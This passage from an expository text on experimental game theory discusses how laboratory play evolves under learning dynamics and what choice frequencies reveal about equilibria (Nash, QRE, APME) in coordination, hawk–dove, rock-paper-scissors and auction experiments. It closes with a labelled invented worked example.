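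This problem disappears if every combination of values is possible. The second bidder must then consider a rival with a value of 1 who bids truthfully. Against that rival, a bid of 2 wins and earns 1, while a bid of 1 only ties and earns 1/2 on average. Velez and Brown show that when people consider every combination of preferences possible, a bossy strategy-proof mechanism works in every APME as long as each lie that changes the outcome without hurting the liar would hurt the liar in some other situation. The second-price auction meets this condition. The probability of that other situation can be arbitrarily small, but the expected loss from lying is then tiny too, so the guarantee may apply only to play extremely close to equilibrium. How close is an open question.

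When uncertainty about values is less complete, the auction may work for some combinations of values and not others. Suppose three bidders' values are either 10, 5 and 5 or 6, 5 and 5. In one APME, each bidder with a value of 5 bids 4 half the time. When both do so, the price falls from 5 to 4. They lose nothing by bidding 4, because the first bidder always wins. If values of 1, 5 and 5 are also possible, bidding 4 lowers a bidder's expected payoff. When the first bidder's value is 1 and the other rival bids 4, a truthful bid of 5 wins outright at a price of 4, but a bid of 4 only ties.

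These guarantees use only the fact that truthful reports keep some positive probability, so they still hold under spite, rounding and other departures from payoff monotonicity that keep this probability positive. They also apply when learning ends outside the set of APMEs. Suppose people with different preferences form separate populations and all reports are in use at the start. Under a payoff-monotone dynamic, a weakly dominant report never grows more slowly than any other, so its share never falls. If play converges, the limit is a Nash equilibrium in which truthful reports have at least their initial share, and any mechanism that meets Velez and Brown's conditions gives the right outcome there.

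## What laboratory play does over time

Experimenters who record the sequence of choices can see whether play moves towards actions with higher payoffs, whether it settles, and where its average ends up. The simplest cases are games in which play reaches a strict equilibrium, because nearly all the learning rules described so far give the same prediction for them.

### Coordination games

In a minimum-effort game, each member of a group chooses an effort level. Everyone's payoff rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with their own. Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same effort is a strict equilibrium, and everyone prefers the one with the highest effort. *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Stephenson, 2018) describes a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which play converged strongly to inefficient equilibria.

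Group size can explain such a result. Suppose effort is 1 or 2, the payoff is twice the lowest effort minus one's own, and 90% of people choose 2. With a single partner, choosing 2 earns 1.8 on average and choosing 1 earns 1. In a group of 15, the other 14 all choose 2 only 23% of the time, so choosing 2 earns about 0.46 on average and choosing 1 still earns 1. Payoff-monotone learning then moves play to the low equilibrium. In 1991, Crawford proposed an adaptive explanation for such experiments, noting that the strict equilibria people reached were close to those that evolutionary stability would select. Imitation and best response would also move play toward the low equilibrium, so the outcome is weak evidence of which rule people follow.

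According to Stephenson, subjects in a coordination experiment by Lim and Neary (2016) often chose a best response to the previous round's play. They deviated less often when the best response paid more, but the payoff of the alternative made no difference. Under the logit rule, the deviation rate depends only on the difference between the two payoffs, so subjects should have deviated more often when the alternative paid more.

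### Hawk–dove with one population or two

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested the prediction that a mixed equilibrium is stable in one population and unstable in two. The row player's payoffs were:

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 15 |
| **Dove** | 3 | 9 |

If a share *s* of opponents choose hawk, playing hawk earns 6 − 9*s* more than playing dove. A single population should therefore converge to two-thirds hawks. With two populations, one should become all hawks, earning 15 each, and the other all doves, earning 3 each.

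Seven groups of 12 people and one of 10 each played 20 two-minute periods. Subjects could switch at any moment, and their screens showed their own payoff and their opponents' average choice and payoff. They faced the whole group in half the periods and only the other subgroup in the rest, and the experimenters never told them which.

| After 120 seconds | Predicted | Estimated from the data |
|---|---|---|
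| One population: hawks | 67% | 69% |
| One population: gap between subgroups | 21 points, from chance alone | 23 points |
| Two populations: hawks | 50% | 58% |
| Two populations: gap between subgroups | 100 points | 60 points |

The same people behaved differently under the two arrangements, in the direction that every payoff-monotone dynamic predicts. With two populations, the gap in play was still growing by about 0.23 points a second, and at that rate it would have taken almost three more minutes to reach 100.

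Persistent noise could also keep the populations from separating fully. A logit rule with η = 1.85 has a rest point with about 88% hawks in one population and 27% in the other, close to the estimates. But the same rule would produce only 59% hawks in a single population, well below the observed share, so unfinished adjustment looks like a better explanation in this experiment. A later hawk–dove experiment by Benndorf and Martinez-Martinez (2017) supports the logit rule more strongly. Stephenson reports that they found both incomplete separation with two populations and too few hawks with one.

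Shorter experiments can give the opposite impression. Oprea and colleagues recall that in a 1996 study by Friedman, with only 10 to 16 rounds per game, two-population play stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81% of cases and came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14%. From those data alone, one might have concluded that the unstable mixed equilibrium was the right prediction.

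Oprea and colleagues also used random starting actions to test which pure equilibrium play would reach. If more than two-thirds of one population and fewer than two-thirds of the other start as hawks, every payoff-monotone dynamic leads to the equilibrium in which the first population plays hawk. When the random start favoured the equilibrium the group had approached in the previous period, play returned to it in 17 of 19 cases. When the start favoured the other equilibrium, play should never have returned to the old one under such a dynamic, but it did in 9 of 20 cases. People evidently remembered who had been aggressive, so their adjustments did not depend on current payoffs alone.

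### Rock-paper-scissors in continuous time

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, compared two versions of the game with the same mixed equilibrium: 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. Each cell gives the row action's payoff in the unstable game, then in the stable one:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 60 / 36 | 0 / 24 | 66 / 66 |
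| **Paper** | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 | 30 / 30 |
| **Scissors** | 0 / 24 | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 |

In the unstable game, losing lowers a player's payoff, relative to a tie, by more than winning raises it, while in the stable game it lowers it by less. A third game is the unstable one with two actions swapped, which should reverse the direction of the cycle.

Eleven groups of eight people each played 25 periods of three minutes, and each person's payoff depended on the group's average mixture. A coloured triangle on the screen showed what every possible mixture would currently earn. In the "slow" treatment, a player's mixture moved gradually towards the point they clicked, taking 10 seconds to go from one pure action to another. In the "instant" treatment, it jumped there. Two further treatments divided each period into 20 rounds. Players could choose mixtures in one of these treatments, but only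 pure actions in the other.

To detect cycles, Cason and colleagues counted how often average play crossed a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle. They also measured the squared distance between average play and the equilibrium, which is the sum of the squared differences in the three shares.

| Game and treatment | Crossings per period in the predicted direction | Crossings in the other direction | Average squared distance |
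|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, slow | 9.3 | 0.9 | 0.014 |
| Unstable, slow | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.044 |
| Reversed unstable, slow | 8.5 | 0.3 | 0.048 |
| Stable, instant | 24.1 | 5.8 | 0.039 |
| Unstable, instant | 30.3 | 1.9 | 0.112 |
| Stable, rounds with mixtures | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.048 |
| Unstable, rounds with mixtures | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.089 |
| Stable, rounds with pure actions | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.093 |
| Unstable, rounds with pure actions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.129 |

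In continuous time, play almost always moved in the predicted direction, and it reversed when the payoffs did. The replicator, best-response and logit dynamics all predict these directions, so the size of the cycles is more informative for choosing between them. In the unstable game, the replicator dynamic spirals out to the boundary, and the best-response dynamic approaches a Shapley triangle with an average squared distance of 0.187. The observed cycles were smaller in every treatment, which fits noisy best responses better.

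The distances for rounds with pure actions need a different benchmark, because eight people independently randomising at the equilibrium would produce an average squared distance of 0.078 by chance alone. Most of the 0.093 and 0.129 in the table could therefore be sampling variation.

Cycles in the stable game were smaller, as predicted, but they persisted. They shrank between the first and last period in all 12 continuous-time blocks of that game, yet play typically remained about 0.1 from the equilibrium. This is evidence against the simple equations, because the periods were long enough for play to get much closer to equilibrium under them. Near the equilibrium, the replicator dynamic shrinks a deviation to about 9% of its size in each circuit, and the logit dynamic shrinks it faster. In the slow treatment, play made about nine circuits per period.

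Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps large enough to overshoot the equilibrium. Random choices could also keep pushing play away from the equilibrium, and ordinary adjustment would then make it spiral back. Play in a small group can therefore keep cycling even if the equilibrium would be stable in a large population.

### Nash averages or Shapley averages

If people discount older observations, the average of play in an unstable game can converge to the time average of the Shapley polygon, known as the TASP. Michel Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins proposed this prediction in 2009. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment it differs from the Nash equilibrium by only a few percentage points. The table compares both with observed averages and with a logit QRE at noise level η = 10:

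| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, both games | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| TASP, unstable game | 24.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% |
| Logit QRE, unstable game | 20.0% | 32.6% | 47.4% |
| Logit QRE, stable game | 24.5% | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| Observed, unstable, instant | 24.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% |
| Observed, stable, instant | 22.6% | 26.9% | 50.4% |
| Observed, unstable, pure rounds | 20.5% | 33.7% | 45.8% |
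| Observed, stable, pure rounds | 24.7% | 32.0% | 43.3% |

The instant treatment supports the TASP, because average play was close to it in the unstable game and closer to Nash in the stable one. But when people chose pure actions in rounds, they used paper too often in the stable game as well, even though the best-response dynamic has no Shapley cycle there. A single noise level fits both games well in this treatment. At η = 10, play under the logit dynamic should settle even in the unstable game, because cycles persist only if η is below about 5.6. An average near the TASP therefore does not by itself show that a Shapley cycle produced it.

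Average payoffs were also higher in the unstable game, as the TASP predicts. But ties pay 60 there and only 36 in the stable game, so any tendency for players to choose the same action would raise payoffs in the unstable game and lower them in the stable one.

*Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2010), an earlier experiment by the same researchers, used a game in which the predictions are much further apart. It added a fourth action, "Dumb", to rock-paper-scissors. Dumb pays 90 against each of the other three actions and 0 against itself, while the others pay 20 against Dumb. Among the original three, a loss pays 0 in both versions of the game. A tie pays 90 and a win 120 in the unstable version, and 60 and 150 in the stable one. In both versions, the Nash equilibrium gives Dumb a probability of one half, and a logit QRE gives it between a quarter and a half. The TASP of the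 unstable version gives it a probability of zero.

In each of 12 sessions, 12 people played in random pairs for 80 rounds, though a tornado warning cut one session to 70. After each round they saw their opponent's choice, their own payoff and the frequencies of all 12 choices. In half the sessions, points converted into dollars at 2.5 times the rate used in the others.

| Game and stakes | Dumb, all rounds | Dumb, last five rounds |
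|---|---|---|
| Unstable, high | 26.3% | 35.6% |
| Unstable, low | 36.8% | 43.9% |
| Stable, high | 37.8% | 42.8% |
| Stable, low | 42.0% | 42.8% |

Stability therefore mattered when stakes were high. Neither Nash equilibrium nor logit QRE can explain this, since each makes the same prediction for both games. But Dumb became more common over time instead of disappearing. Six further high-stakes sessions, with 72 new subjects, ran for 160 rounds. In the second half, subjects in the unstable game chose Dumb 33% to 40% of the time. The estimated long-run share of Dumb remained significantly below one half in the unstable game but not in the stable one.

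Whether 160 rounds are enough depends on how quickly people forget. Under fictitious play with full memory, each run of an action near the Shapley cycle lasts three times as long as the last, because a loss lowers the payoff from a tie by three times as much as a win raises it. The total number of rounds played therefore grows 27-fold over one circuit, so a circuit that began in round 6 would end around round 160. People who forget quickly would cycle much sooner. In simulations where each past round counted 80% as much as the following one, Cason and colleagues found a difference between the two games within 80 rounds. They also asked the 144 subjects in the shorter sessions to report their beliefs about opponents, and full memory best fitted the reports of 92 of them.

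No single learning rule accounts for all the results. Cason and colleagues fitted a general model that includes fictitious play and reinforcement as special cases. The estimates suggested that people learned only from the payoffs they actually received, as in reinforcement learning. But people behaved differently in the stable and unstable games, whereas simulated reinforcement learners behaved alike in both. The estimated sensitivity to payoffs was also too low for the logit dynamic to produce a persistent cycle.

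### Rock-paper-scissors in rounds

The continuous-time study may have run too few rounds to show a slow cycle. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) followed 60 groups of six students for 300 rounds each. Students played in random pairs and saw only their own payoff and the two actions in their pair. A loss paid 0, a tie paid 1 and a win paid *a*, which varied across groups. In equilibrium, players choose each action with probability one third. Under the replicator dynamic, this equilibrium is stable if *a* is above 2 and unstable if *a* is below 2.

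Average play was close to the equilibrium, at 36% rock, 33% paper and 32% scissors. But the groups also cycled, from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors:

| Payoff from winning, *a* | 1.1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles per round, observed | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Cycles per round, response model | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

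A circuit took between 32 and 56 rounds on average, so a 20-round period would usually contain less than one circuit. The cycles were slightly faster in the second half of the sessions. They persisted even at *a* = 100, where the replicator dynamic would shrink deviations to about 3% of their size per circuit. With only six people, random choices constantly disturb play, so the cycles do not show that the equilibrium is unstable.

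Wang and colleagues explain the cycles by how people react to winning, tying and losing. Winners tended to repeat their action. When *a* was at least 2, losers most often switched to the action that would have beaten their opponent's last choice. The second row of the table comes from a model that uses these response rates. The rates come from the same sessions, so the close fit shows that such reactions are enough to produce the cycles but does not test the model on new data. The model is also not a clear alternative to best response, because repeating after a win and switching this way after a loss are both best responses to the opponent's last action.

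*A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) argues that Cason and colleagues' counting method also hid cycles. It corrects two mathematical errors, moves the counting line across the whole triangle, and then reports significant cycles in all the treatments played in rounds.

*An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues, 2015) measured distance from equilibrium instead. In each of 30 sessions, 12 people played 100 rounds, and each person's choice was matched against those of all 11 others. The payoffs had the same form, with *a* equal to 1.1, 2 or 4. After each round, subjects saw how many people had chosen each action in half the sessions, and the group's average payoff in the other half.

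The distance was the number of people who would have to change action to reach an even split of four, four and four. If everyone randomised independently at the equilibrium, a session's average distance would be about 1.9, and 95% of sessions would fall between 1.70 and 2.11. At *a* = 1.1, nine of ten sessions were above that range. Of the 20 sessions at *a* = 2 and *a* = 4, 19 were within it and one was below. The difference remained when Hoffman and colleagues used only the last 50 rounds, so slow initial learning does not explain it.

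These results support the prediction that play stays further from an unstable equilibrium. But *a* = 1.1 also changes the incentive to coordinate. If everyone chooses the same action, each earns 1 per round, compared with 0.7 at the equilibrium, so people might have bunched together for that reason. In Wang, Xu and Zhou's experiment, people were especially likely to repeat their last action at *a* = 1.1, which could also have kept play further from the equilibrium.

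Hoffman and colleagues also found evidence of learning from payoffs. Subjects who saw the group's average payoff were 14.1 percentage points more likely to repeat an action that had earned more than the average than one that had earned less. In those sessions, rounds with more scissors tended to come before rounds with more rock, as they would in a cycle, at all three values of *a*. Play can therefore rotate in the predicted direction even when it looks no different from independent randomisation in its distance from equilibrium.

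### Distinguishing between learning rules

Stephenson's experiment used a continuous-time version of matching pennies. Attackers wanted to choose the target that defenders neglected, and defenders wanted to choose the one under attack. Some treatments also rewarded people for choosing the same target as others on their own side, where *C* is the strength of this reward. In every treatment, the only equilibrium has half of the attackers and half of the defenders choosing each target.

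Near this equilibrium, deviations grow at rate *C*/2 under the replicator dynamic, so the equilibrium is unstable for any positive *C*. Under the logit dynamic they grow at rate *C*/(2η) − 1, so play settles if *C* is less than 2η. Stephenson observed significant cycles in all treatments, but play stayed close to the equilibrium when *C* was zero or small and spread widely when *C* was large. The logit dynamic fits this pattern. The best-response and Smith dynamics fit it partly, since they predict a permanent cycle for every positive *C* but a smaller one when *C* is small.

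Stephenson's subjects also switched frequently from better-paid actions to worse ones. This is evidence against the best-response and Smith dynamics, in which nobody makes such switches. It does not rule out payoff-monotone dynamics, which restrict only the net movement of the population and can arise even when people copy others without comparing payoffs.

In *Eigenmanifold in Game*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in experiments from 2021 and 2026 in which people chose prices or locations from a continuous range. They divided the range into bins and approximated the replicator dynamic near the Nash equilibrium with a linear system. Such a system has several natural patterns of oscillation, and each predicts how strongly play should rotate between any two bins. The researchers then compared a weighted combination of these patterns with the rotation in the data.

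The patterns explained a significant part of the rotation in all six versions of the game, whether there were 10 bins or 100. With at least 50 bins, the fastest-oscillating pattern always had the greatest weight. The statistical significance increased enormously with the number of bins, but the evidence did not grow by as much, because the 45 pairs formed by 10 bins and the 4,950 formed by 100 all come from the same players' choices.

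The comparison also provides little evidence about which rule people followed. Near a Nash equilibrium, the replicator dynamic and the logit dynamic with little noise oscillate in almost the same patterns, and differ mainly in how fast the oscillations grow or shrink. Wang, Yao and colleagues' measure doesn't capture growth or shrinkage, so a close fit supports the predicted direction of motion but doesn't show whether play would eventually converge.

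## What choice frequencies can show about equilibrium

Experimenters often summarise their results in a single table of choice frequencies, pooled over people and rounds. Pooling discards the order of play and the differences between people, and conclusions about equilibrium often depend on both.

### Averages near an equilibrium

Cycling play can produce the same average choice frequencies as a mixed equilibrium, so averages close to the equilibrium frequencies are weak evidence that anyone was playing the equilibrium. When the same two people play a zero-sum game repeatedly, equilibrium also requires each player's choices to be independent of past play, because otherwise the opponent could exploit the pattern.

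One test of independence counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same action. If someone shows heads 50 times and tails 50 times in random order, we expect about 51 runs, with a standard deviation of about 5. Strict alternation produces 100 runs, and switching every ten rounds produces 10.

Slow drift is harder to detect this way. A player who shows heads with probability 70% for 50 rounds and 30% for the next 50 will produce about 43 runs, which could easily happen by chance. Comparing the two halves works better, because the gap of 40 percentage points is about four standard errors.

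In 1987 Barry O'Neill reported an experiment in which each player held an ace, a two, a three and a joker. The row player won if both chose the joker or if they chose different number cards; otherwise, the column player won. In equilibrium both players choose the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time, and row wins 40% of rounds. Twenty-five pairs played 105 rounds each. Row players chose the joker 36.2% of the time, column players chose it 42.6% of the time, and row won 41.0% of rounds.

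The win rate is weaker evidence of equilibrium play than it looks, since row would win 43.75% of rounds if players chose all four cards equally often. The joker frequencies are also further from equilibrium than they look, because with 2,625 independent choices per role, chance would typically move them by only about one percentage point. James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and rejected the equilibrium frequencies. They also found that many players' choices depended on the cards they and their opponent had played earlier.

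Professional tennis players have more practice at being unpredictable. A server chooses a side, and the receiver tries to anticipate it. Researchers don't know the payoffs, so they cannot calculate the equilibrium frequencies. But a server who mixes in equilibrium must win the same share of points on both sides. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders tested this with 40 groups of serves from ten matches. They rejected equal win rates at the 5% level in only one group, when chance alone would produce about two rejections. However, the servers switched sides too often for their choices to be independent.

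The low number of rejections could partly reflect small samples. Suppose a server wins 70% of points on one side and 60% on the other, and serves 75 times to each. A test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later studied almost 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's play was closer to the theory than women's, and higher-ranked players were closer than lower-ranked ones.

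Serial dependence matters less when people face a new random opponent each round. A large population can then be in equilibrium even if every individual would fail a runs test, because no opponent knows whom they are facing. Experimenters who use this matching should check whether the population's choice frequencies are steady over time.

### Frequencies far from an equilibrium

Suppose that in the asymmetric matching pennies game, where row earns 9 from heads-heads, row players show heads 64% of the time and column players 30%. Both frequencies are well away from the Nash equilibrium of 50% and 16.7%. Against these frequencies, row earns 1.6 more from heads than from tails, and column earns 0.56 more from tails than from heads. Both populations therefore choose their better action more often than their worse one.

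We can also calculate how much money the players give up. Row chooses the worse action 36% of the time and loses 1.6 each time, an average loss of 0.58 per round compared with always choosing heads. Column loses 0.17 per round. These losses measure how far the players are from mutual best responses, not how far their choices are from the equilibrium frequencies. In a game with small payoff differences, play can be far from every equilibrium even though nobody loses much.

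In 2008, Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura compared Nash equilibrium with four alternatives, using twelve two-by-two games that each had a single mixed equilibrium. Groups played each game for 200 rounds. The first alternative was QRE. In the second, action-sampling equilibrium, people best respond to a small sample of their opponents' choices. In the third, payoff-sampling equilibrium, they compare small samples of the payoffs from their own actions. The fourth, impulse balance equilibrium, assumes that people feel drawn towards whichever action would have paid more last time, with extra weight on losses, and that these pulls cancel out on average.

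In the original analysis, Nash equilibrium fitted worst and impulse balance fitted best. In 2011 Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree corrected some errors in the calculations. Nash equilibrium was still clearly worst, but the other four concepts then fitted about equally well. The average frequencies in a two-by-two game are only two numbers, so several quite different accounts of behaviour can come close to them. The results are therefore evidence against exact Nash play in these games, but only weak evidence about how people were choosing.

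### Testing whether better actions are more common

Researchers can test payoff-monotone play without fitting a model of noise. They estimate what each action earns against the other players' frequencies and check whether the more common actions earn more. Velez and Brown point out that this requires a lot of data, because the payoff estimates depend on the whole distribution of the other players' choices, including rare ones.

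The three-by-three extension of Myerson's game illustrates the problem. Suppose *c*₁ = 2, and column chooses b1 1.5% of the time and b3 1% of the time. Then row's expected payoff is 0.005 lower from a1 than from a2. In a sample of 500 column choices, we would expect only seven or eight cases of b1 and five of b3, and the estimated difference would have the wrong sign almost 30% of the time. We would need about 8,800 choices for the true difference to be twice the standard error of the estimate.

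Weak dominance provides a test that needs less data, because under weakly payoff-monotone play a weakly dominated action is never more common than the action that dominates it. In the same game, we only need to count how often row chooses a3 and how often row chooses a2, which weakly dominates a3. The test needs no data on column's play, and it works even if people have mistaken beliefs about their opponents. It can reject payoff-monotone play but cannot confirm it, and many games have no weakly dominated actions.

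The dominance test is also safer with pooled data. Suppose action A pays 3 if the opponent chooses left and 0 otherwise, while B pays 2 if the opponent chooses right and 0 otherwise:

| | First half | Second half | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents choosing left | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Payoff from A | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Payoff from B | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Players choosing A | 55% | 10% | 32.5% |

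Players choose the better action more often in each half, but the pooled data suggest that they prefer the worse one. This cannot happen with a weakly dominated action, because if players in each period choose it no more often than the action that dominates it, they also choose it no more often in total.

A less demanding test is whether actions with higher estimated payoffs tend to be more common. Velez and Brown found strong support for this association in experiments on dividing property fairly and on mechanisms where telling the truth is weakly dominant. But they also found that choice frequencies did not always follow the full payoff ranking in second-price auctions and pivotal mechanisms.

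### Overbidding in second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the lower of two bids above a bidder's value weakly dominates the higher one. For example, a bidder with a value of 5 faces a rival with a value of 10. If the rival bids 10, the bidder loses the auction with a bid of either 6 or 9. If the rival bids 7, the bidder wins with a bid of 9 and pays 7 for an item worth 5, but with a bid of 6 loses the auction and pays nothing. Payoff-monotone play therefore requires 6 to be at least as common as 9, and the truthful bid of 5 to be at least as common as 6.

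A spiteful bidder who knows the rival's value might prefer 9, because it raises the price the rival has to pay. In a 2007 experiment, James Andreoni, Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim found that losing bidders often bid above their values when they knew everyone else's, and attributed the pattern to spite. Velez and Brown (2020), in *Empirical strategy-proofness*, observed that untruthful bidding persists mainly when bidders know each other's values. They later calculated the following figures from the experiment's data, which cover 300 auctions and 1,200 bids in each condition, with the same sets of values in both:

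| | Bidders know only their own value | Bidders know all values |
|---|---|---|
| Bids equal to the bidder's value | 68% | 51% |
| Average revenue, in tokens | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| Price equals the second-highest value | 67% | 37% |
| Average gap between price and second-highest value | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| The same gap in the last ten rounds | 1.0% | 15.1% |
| Winner's value as a share of the highest value | 98% | 95% |

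The second-highest value averaged 56.5 tokens. When bidders knew only their own values, average revenue was almost exactly equal to this, even though a third of the individual prices were wrong, because prices that were too high and too low mostly cancelled out. The errors nearly disappeared only in the later rounds, but a researcher who looked only at average revenue would have concluded that the auction worked almost perfectly from the start.

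When bidders knew all the values, the errors persisted. This fits the earlier result that a second-price auction has no bad APME if every combination of values is possible, but may have one if bidders know the values. Spite could also explain the difference, because overbidding is riskier for a bidder who does not know whether the rival's value is high enough to win, so the result does not confirm payoff monotonicity.

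The pivotal mechanism applies a similar idea to a public project. People report how much they value the project, and it goes ahead if the total is high enough. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays for the resulting loss to the others. Reporting truthfully is weakly dominant, but there are many other Nash equilibria. In a 2006 experiment, Timothy Cason and colleagues compared this mechanism with one in which truthful reporting was the only Nash equilibrium. People used their dominant strategies less often under the pivotal mechanism, where choice frequencies sometimes violated the dominance ranking.

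Some people may not see that truth-telling is dominant. *Empirical strategy-proofness* cites a 2019 experiment by Masuda and colleagues in which telling bidders this raised the share of truthful bids from 20% to 47%. If payoff differences influence choices only when people notice them, an experiment's instructions can affect whether play is payoff-monotone.

### Two auctions with the same Nash outcomes

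Comparing two games can be more informative than measuring how well a theory fits one. Suppose two partners own an object together, and each bids to take it over. The higher bidder gets the object and pays the other partner the higher bid in a winner-bid auction, or the lower bid in a loser-bid auction.

If the partners know that the object is worth 100 to one of them and 200 to the other, the efficient Nash equilibria of both auctions allow any whole-number payment from 50 to 100. The partner with the higher value gets the object and prefers a low payment. *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* shows that the APMEs of the two auctions are very different:

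| Prediction | Payment in the winner-bid auction | Payment in the loser-bid auction |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient Nash equilibrium | 50 to 100 | 50 to 100 |
| Undominated equilibrium | 50 | 100 |
| APME, apart from rounding | 50 to 60 | 90 to 100 |

The loser-bid figures assume that much higher bids are possible. In experiments by Brown and Velez, the winner-bid auction favoured the partner with the higher value, and the loser-bid auction favoured the other partner. The full set of Nash equilibria is the same for both auctions, so it cannot explain this difference. The biases were also less extreme than undominated equilibrium predicts, which favours APME. A general habit of bidding high or low would not easily explain the results either, because it would tend to push payments in the same direction in both auctions.

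A related experiment suggests that money was not the only motive. In the earlier partnership game with bids of 10, 15 and 20, Underdog might bid 15 to discourage Top Dog from bidding 10. Velez and Brown describe a version in which Top Dog moves first. Once Top Dog has bid 10, Underdog can no longer influence that bid, and the equivalent of bidding 15 gives Underdog 5 instead of 10. Underdogs still made that choice with high probability.

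Velez and Brown see this as a way of enforcing a division that Underdog considers fair. That is plausible, but it would mean that money does not fully describe the players' payoffs. If Underdog would choose 15 even when it costs money, the frequency of 15 in the simultaneous game is weaker evidence that the players reached an equilibrium in monetary payoffs. Sequential versions of a game can therefore help researchers distinguish a strategic motive from a preference about how the money is divided.

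### Can the models be wrong?

Haile and colleagues showed that unrestricted QRE can fit any behaviour. Suppose a researcher wants to explain frequencies of 20%, 70% and 10% for three actions. The researcher can assume that one action's payoff receives a bonus larger than any payoff difference, and that the bonus goes to the first action with probability 20%, the second with probability 70% and the third with probability 10%. The player always chooses the action with the bonus, so the model reproduces the frequencies exactly in any game.

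The model becomes testable if the researcher must keep the same shocks when the payoffs change. With such large bonuses, a modest change in payoffs would leave the predicted frequencies unchanged. Another solution is to restrict play within a single game. Velez and Brown (2019) recount in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* that Goeree and colleagues responded to the criticism by requiring payoff monotonicity. With three actions and no ties, only one of the six possible rankings of a player's frequencies then agrees with the payoffs.

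A model can also be too restrictive. The earlier example with three actions showed that the logit rule and other models with exchangeable shocks cannot produce all payoff-monotone frequencies.

Velez and Brown recommend comparing everything a model can produce with everything its basic assumption allows. If the model can produce only part of what the assumption allows, a poor fit may just mean that the assumed form of noise is wrong. Regular QRE covers all payoff-monotone play that uses every action, so if players in a single game choose a lower-payoff action more often than a higher-payoff one, that is evidence against regular QRE as a whole.

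Passing the ranking test may be only weak evidence of equilibrium, however, because uniformly random play is always weakly payoff-monotone. To argue that play is near an APME, a researcher must also show that it is close to mutual best responses. Logit estimates offer some indirect evidence of this. Velez and Brown note that when experimenters estimate the logit model separately for earlier and later rounds, the noise level is usually lower in the later ones.

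In 2021, Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed M equilibrium, which predicts a set of choices and beliefs instead of a single point. Players must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, given how others actually play. Their beliefs must rank the actions in the same order but do not have to be accurate. In the asymmetric matching pennies game, for example, suppose column shows heads 25% of the time and row players believe it is 40%. Heads is row's better action under both figures, so the mistake is consistent with M equilibrium. A belief of 10% would not be, because it would make tails look better.

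M equilibrium has no noise level to estimate, and researchers can test it by asking people for their beliefs as well as recording their choices. But it is a weaker claim than Nash equilibrium, because row players in the example could stay wrong about their opponents indefinitely, as long as the error did not change which action looked best.

### A worked example

Suppose 20 people always play as row and 20 as column, with new random pairs in each of 100 rounds. The payoffs are

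| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

M weakly dominates B. In the only Nash equilibrium, row chooses T and M half the time each, and column chooses L a third of the time. These invented results show each action's frequency, followed by its average payoff against the other role's frequencies:

| | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 51–100 | Pooled | Equilibrium |
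|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 62% (1.80) | 38% (1.00) | 50% (1.40) | 50% (1.33) |
| M | 30% (1.10) | 54% (1.50) | 42% (1.30) | 50% (1.33) |
| B | 8% (0.55) | 8% (0.75) | 8% (0.65) | 0% (0.67) |
| L | 45% (0.38) | 25% (0.62) | 35% (0.50) | 33% (0.50) |
| R | 55% (0.62) | 75% (0.38) | 65% (0.50) | 67% (0.50) |

We can check them as follows.

1. **Compare the pooled frequencies with equilibrium.** They are close, apart from the 8% of choices that go to B. The pooled column alone would suggest that people had nearly learned the equilibrium.
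2. **Look for changes over time.** T falls by 24 percentage points and L by 20. Play was moving around the equilibrium, so the pooled figures describe neither half well.
3. **Compare frequencies and payoffs within each period.** Row's ranking is correct in both halves. Column's is correct in the first half, but in the second half R is three times as common as L although it pays less. Column players may have been slow to react after row players moved from T to M. A payoff-monotone dynamic allows this kind of delay, but payoff-monotone play does not.
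4. **Check dominated actions person by person.** B is less common than M overall. But suppose two row players chose B 70 times each and M only 10 times each. They violate the dominance ranking, and the other 18 players conceal it in the total. Spite cannot explain their choices, because column's payoff is the same whether row chooses M or B.
5. **Calculate what players could have gained.** Against the second-half frequencies, row players earn 1.25 on average and could earn 1.50 by always choosing M. Column players earn 0.44 and could earn 0.62 by always choosing L. The pooled data give possible gains of only 0.10 for row and none for column, which makes play look closer to mutual best responses than it was in either half.
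6. **Count independent observations.** All 40 people influenced each other, so the 4,000 choices come from a single independent group. A standard error that treats every choice as independent would be much too small. Several separate groups would show whether the same movement happens again.
7. **Decide which equilibrium claims the game can test.** Every finite game has at least one APME, so the only Nash equilibrium here must be one. However long people played, this game could not show whether payoff-monotone play avoids the equilibria that APME rules out. For that, the experimenter would need a game such as Myerson's, with at least one Nash equilibrium that is not an APME.
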